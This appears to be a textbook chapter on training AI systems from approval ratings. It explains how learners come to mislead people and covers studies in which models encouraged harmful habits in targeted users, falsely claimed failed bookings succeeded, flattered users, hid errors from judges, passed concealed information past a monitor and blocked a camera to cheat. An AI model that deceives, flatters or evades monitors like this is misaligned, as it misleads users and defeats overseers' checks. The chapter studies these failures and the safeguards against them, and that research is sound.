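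| Judgements used in training | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Average value of decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the simulated result | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's first ratings hardly distinguished a chatbot that left them worse off than buying nothing from one that helped them, but the ratings they gave after learning the result did. The harmful chatbot, trained on immediate judgements, had learned to make false claims about products, so poor forecasting alone does not explain its customers' first ratings. With the other chatbot, the average rating barely changed once people knew the result, and the first ratings correlated with the value of their decisions. The study is therefore strong evidence for collecting ratings after the result is known when a system misleads its users, but it gives little reason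 to wait when the advice is honest.

Real results can take weeks, and many users will not come back to rate them. Simulated results are faster but may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors give the chatbot no incentive to mislead, because the simulated result does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over many stages. Because language models supplied all the training judgements, the experiment doesn't show how well a chatbot would learn from judgements people make in hindsight.

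When people judge advice after seeing how it turned out, their approval also depends on luck, so good advice can get a thumbs-down. Yes-or-no judgements of results can favour options that usually turn out slightly well but sometimes go very badly.

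## What happens when the learner can win approval without doing better?

The shopping chatbot that learned from immediate ratings made false claims because those claims earned good ratings. Its customers rated it sincerely, but their mistakes were no longer accidental, because training had favoured the replies that caused them. Any learner that varies its outputs and repeats the ones people approve of can learn to mislead people without any intention to deceive.

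When rating errors consistently favour one kind of reply, more feedback makes the problem worse, because these errors don't cancel out as random ones do. Suppose users approve of honest replies 70% of the time and of flattering but less useful ones 80% of the time. If a softmax learner with a learning rate of 0.05 starts by flattering 5% of the time, its flattery rate rises on average to 50% after about 1,240 ratings and to 95% after about 1,240 more.

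### Repeated training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this can go, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model held new conversations with users simulated by another language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on them with KTO before the next round.

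They used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

| Conversation | Why a bad reply could win approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Help with a booking | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the failure | Claim success, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
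| Advice on a risky action | A user who takes the risk enjoys it and rates later replies more highly | Omit the dangers, so that more users take the risk |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The original model had behaved well in almost all the conversations, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One simulated user was a pharmacist who wanted to take medication from work and sell it to pay for gambling. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to hide it from colleagues. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

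### How a model can single out 2% of users

Probably not everyone who talks to a chatbot about an addiction wants the habit encouraged, so the researchers repeated the therapy-style experiment with a mixture of users. Some had a background note that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only they rewarded harmful replies. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

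The arithmetic of averages explains this. Suppose susceptible users always approve of a harmful reply and disapprove of a good one, and everyone else does the opposite. If the model had to treat all users alike, harmful replies would earn an average of

$$0.02\times1+0.98\times(-1)=-0.96,$$

and training would eliminate them. But the note about the user is part of the prompt, so it is part of the state, and each state has its own average. For susceptible users, a harmful reply earns +1. Their small numbers slow the learning, because the model sees their prompts less often, but they don't change its direction.

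The model could learn to target susceptible users even without notes describing them as gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the original notes, perhaps because a model with safety training is more careful with users described as gullible. In another follow-up, the two groups had identical openings, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others.

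Such targeting is hard to detect. The trained models often did no worse than the original on public tests of toxic language and sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what pleases them rather than what is true or useful). When only 2% of users had been susceptible, their scores were no different from the original's. The test prompts do not contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

### Safety data and filters

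Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out training conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried guiding the filter with a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

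In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, although the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deception. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it left.

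A filter makes its own mistakes in judging replies. Training then favours replies that please the user and pass the filter, so if the filter catches only obvious lies, subtler lies become the best way to earn approval.

### How much depends on the simulated users?

All the feedback in these experiments came from simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies. The researchers also concede that some of the settings were unrealistic, since the booking tool kept failing and risky actions led to better ratings later on. The experiments show the effect of training on such feedback, but not how often real people give it.

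Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion needs only a small minority of users to give feedback of this kind. That is a good answer to the objection that the users were untypical, but the simulation also used an unrealistic amount of feedback. The simulator rated every conversation, and an eighth of them became training examples, whereas Meta AI's users put a heart on about one message in a thousand. If a susceptible 2% of users reacted at the same rate as everyone else, a million messages would bring only about 20 hearts from them, which may be too few to learn from, but a billion messages would bring about 20,000. The risk of targeting therefore probably grows with the size of the service, though nobody has tested this with real ratings.

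The researchers also claim that imperfect feedback is the root cause, regardless of the algorithm. In early experiments they used a form of expert iteration, which trains the model to imitate only its best-rated conversations, and got similar results more slowly and less reliably. Two algorithms are a small sample, but the claim is plausible for harm within a single reply. If a bad reply earns the highest average approval, any method that fully maximises approval will learn to produce it, and a reward model that accurately predicts the same feedback will give it the highest score.

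The algorithm still affects how quickly a learner finds such replies and how far it exploits them. One round of KTO on stored conversations can only reinforce behaviour that already appears in them, or something close to it, whereas repeated rounds let the model build on each small success. The objective also matters when a scheme for winning approval takes several steps, because an objective that ignores later approval gives the learner no incentive to prepare for it.

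### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users saw a milder version of the problem in April 2025. OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

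OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail about the training.

OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness and safety, rather than updating the policy directly from approval and disapproval as COACH and KTO do. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Users have not yet rated a newly written reply, so this signal presumably came from a model that predicts their ratings, although OpenAI does not describe how it worked. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

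A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering reply wins when

$$0.6(1-w)+0.9w>0.8(1-w)+0.5w,$$

which means whenever $w$ is more than one third. Moving the weight from 30% to 40% would reverse the direction of training for this pair, even though the primary signal still counted for more.

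Thumbs data may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that separates the causes.

More generally, tests that rely on user approval can miss sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But such trials are judged partly by thumbs ratings and users' preferences between replies, so a model that had learned to please users would do well. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had liked the model. It has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good, and give heavy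 weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Do people trust a model that flatters them?

Evidence from real people suggests that agreement earns higher ratings than it deserves. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 widely used language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a quarrel. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

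They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit users had ruled against them, and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Afterwards, those whose chatbot took their side felt more in the right than the others, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right.

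People also rated agreeable replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments. In the live chat and one of the imagined quarrels, they trusted the agreeable model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often described it as "objective" or "fair". Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said that users know models flatter them, but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic (Stanford University, 2026).

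If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings follow these quality ratings, agreement earns extra approval whether or not the user was right. The imagined quarrels are better evidence for this than the live chats, because other people had already judged the participant's side to be wrong. In the live chats, some participants may have been right and deserved support. All three experiments compared only agreement with disapproval, so they don't show how people would rate a tactful reply that took no side.

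Making replies sound less warm would probably not help. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both whether the reply took the user's side and whether it sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Taking the user's side affected how far people felt in the right and wanted to make amends, but the tone made no significant difference.

The study does not show that training on approval made the 11 models agreeable. The models had gone through many kinds of training, and Williams and colleagues note that some sycophancy may come from the text models learn from before anyone rates their replies.

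### When the judge sees only part of what happened

A person can also approve of bad work because they can't see the evidence against it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The user sees only the log. If the user assumes that a log without errors means nothing went wrong, the assistant learns to hide errors.

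Suppose a successful installation is worth +1, a failed one −1 and leaving the computer alone 0. The assistant succeeds 30% of the time, so trying is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and it should leave the computer alone. Success produces a clear message. After an empty log, the user is 90% sure that the assistant did nothing and allows a 10% chance of a hidden failure, which makes the empty log look worth −0.1. Trying and hiding any failure then looks worth

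$$0.3\times1+0.7\times(-0.1)=0.23.$$

This looks better to the user than doing nothing, which looks worth −0.1. If the assistant could not hide its errors, the user would see how bad trying is, and the learner would correctly choose to do nothing.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its value as it appears to the judge. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates outcomes and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which the judge underestimates them. The gap between appearance and truth is then

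$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

Now compare the truly best policy, $\pi^*$, with a policy $\pi$ that looks at least as good but is really worse. The gap must be larger for $\pi$, so

$$E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi)>E^+(\pi^*)-E^-(\pi^*).$$

A learner can win more approval without doing better only if the judge overestimates its policy $\pi$ more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, and hiding errors is an example. They call the second overjustification, in which the learner spends effort on making good work visible, such as by filling the log with needless detail.

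The theorem assumes that people compare pairs of outcomes, that data is unlimited, and that what happened fully determines what the judge sees. It should carry over to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that follow the apparent value, because the problem comes from what the judge can see, not how the judge answers. The gap disappears on average if the judge knows the learner's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic.

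One remedy is to model what the judge could see and correct for it. Small experiments by Lang and colleagues suggest this can help, but it requires knowing what the judge believes about the unseen part. In some cases, even unlimited feedback is not enough to determine which outcomes are really better.

Judges can also miss an error in plain view, because checking takes time or skill. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models that answer questions and write programs, and found that training with an imperfect reward taught them to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every check, correctness rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the model had no incentive to explain its answers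 well, so people often said they were unsure. A learner trained on approval alone would therefore have moved away from some of the better answers.

### A learner that optimises one approval at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a safeguard against one form of this problem. The learner maximises only the reward for its current step. The overseer, a person or a model acting for one, approves of a step if it seems useful for the rest of the task.

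An ordinary learner picks the action with the highest $r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')$, so it takes account of every reward it can expect later. A MONA learner instead picks the action with the highest

$$r(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. TAMER and COACH without a trace are short-sighted in the same way, but a long eligibility trace would undo this.

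Suppose a learner writes a summary and then makes a decision based on it. A slanted summary earns slightly less approval but makes the decision look better.

| Summary | Approval for the summary | Approval for the decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Slanted | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

An ordinary learner slants the summary because it compares the totals. When a MONA learner writes the summary, it compares only 0.8 with 0.7, so it has no reason to slant it. This holds as long as the slanted summary looks no better to the overseer than the plain one at that point, even if the overseer doesn't notice the slant or understand its purpose.

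### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues ran three experiments comparing ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, giving each step the same feedback under both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An automatic judge rewarded tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on good hidden tests. The researchers had prompted the model to program badly at the start so that training had room to improve it.

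In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. Nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor checked the whole text and penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. The monitor almost never penalised this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

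This shows that a judge can read every word and still miss what a text conveys. The monitor did not cause the concealment, though. When the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, the ordinary model still hid the nationality in the tone. They think it did so because the original model already tended to avoid the subject.

The third experiment used a simple grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Delivering one box in 6 steps earns a total of 0.94, while first blocking the camera and then delivering both boxes in 20 steps earns 1.80. Learners that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, while the MONA learner delivered one box as intended. With noise added to the approval, learners needed to plan further ahead to do the task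 well, but even with a lot of noise, at least one planning distance worked without any cheating.

### Approval must not depend on the result

MONA stops working if the overseer waits to see the outcome before giving approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of a model make the decision and using the result as approval for the summary. The learner again found a way to pass on the nationality, this time to the frozen model, because any summary that led to a high score earned high approval, whatever the reason for the score.

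Even an accurate forecast can cause a problem, because it may lead the overseer to approve of a summary without knowing why it will succeed. For example, if the overseer asked a prediction market how well the summary would do, traders might spot the hidden clue and correctly predict a high score.

This seems to conflict with the shopping experiment, where ratings given after a simulated result produced a more honest chatbot, but the two experiments involve different failures. Waiting for the result helps when a reply looks good at first but turns out badly in a way the person can see, and does harm when the learner can influence how the result looks. The chatbot's claims couldn't change whether a product had 8K resolution, but the loan model's summary affected the decision that the result measured. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the shopping result but expect approval based on foresight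 to be safer for systems more capable than people.

### What MONA costs

A MONA learner will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. It also has difficulty learning good plans whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. For these reasons, the researchers advised developers in 2025 to rely on better monitoring for now and to keep MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer check.

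A sceptic could argue that developers can correct long-term cheating whenever they see it, so MONA is worth its drawbacks only if serious cheating stays hidden. The loan experiment shows that a sensible monitor can miss such cheating, but the researchers designed the task to make this likely. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training would produce hidden cheating.

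The grid experiment calculated good approval exactly, which no real overseer could do. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to replace this calculation with approval that a program learns from examples. In the original team's released data for a neural-network learner, the learner blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes with ordinary training and in none with MONA, and the MONA learner did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best version of learned approval, the learner never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

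That result is weak evidence about safety, since a learner that mostly fails at everything has few chances to cheat. Heath makes this point and notes that the runs were mostly single trials of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Another weakness is that the learned approval relied partly on a classifier that predicted cheating. Training that classifier requires examples that someone has already recognised as cheating, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise it.

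### Why MONA cannot stop a flattering reply

MONA removes the incentive to give up approval now for more approval later. A flattering reply wins approval at once, so MONA does not remove the incentive to flatter. If an honest answer earns 0.6 and a flattering one earns 0.8, a learner that looks only at the current step picks the flattering one, just as an ordinary learner would. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy of this kind. The programming task had a similar loophole, because a program could store the expected answer to each test, which takes only one step.

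The MONA paper recommends making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, and combining MONA with methods that help people evaluate difficult work. Smaller steps would help with a long program, because an overseer might catch a trick in one part that they would miss in the whole. They would not help much with flattery, which can fit in a sentence. MONA also does nothing to remove habits from earlier training unless the overseer disapproves of them.

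MONA could help in only one of the four kinds of conversation that Williams and colleagues studied. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the model wrote a single reply, so there was no later approval for MONA to exclude. In the booking conversations, a false claim of success pleased the user immediately. In the conversations about risky actions, persuading the user to take the risk led to better ratings later in the conversation. MONA would remove this incentive to give bad advice, provided that the user's first rating did not already reward it.
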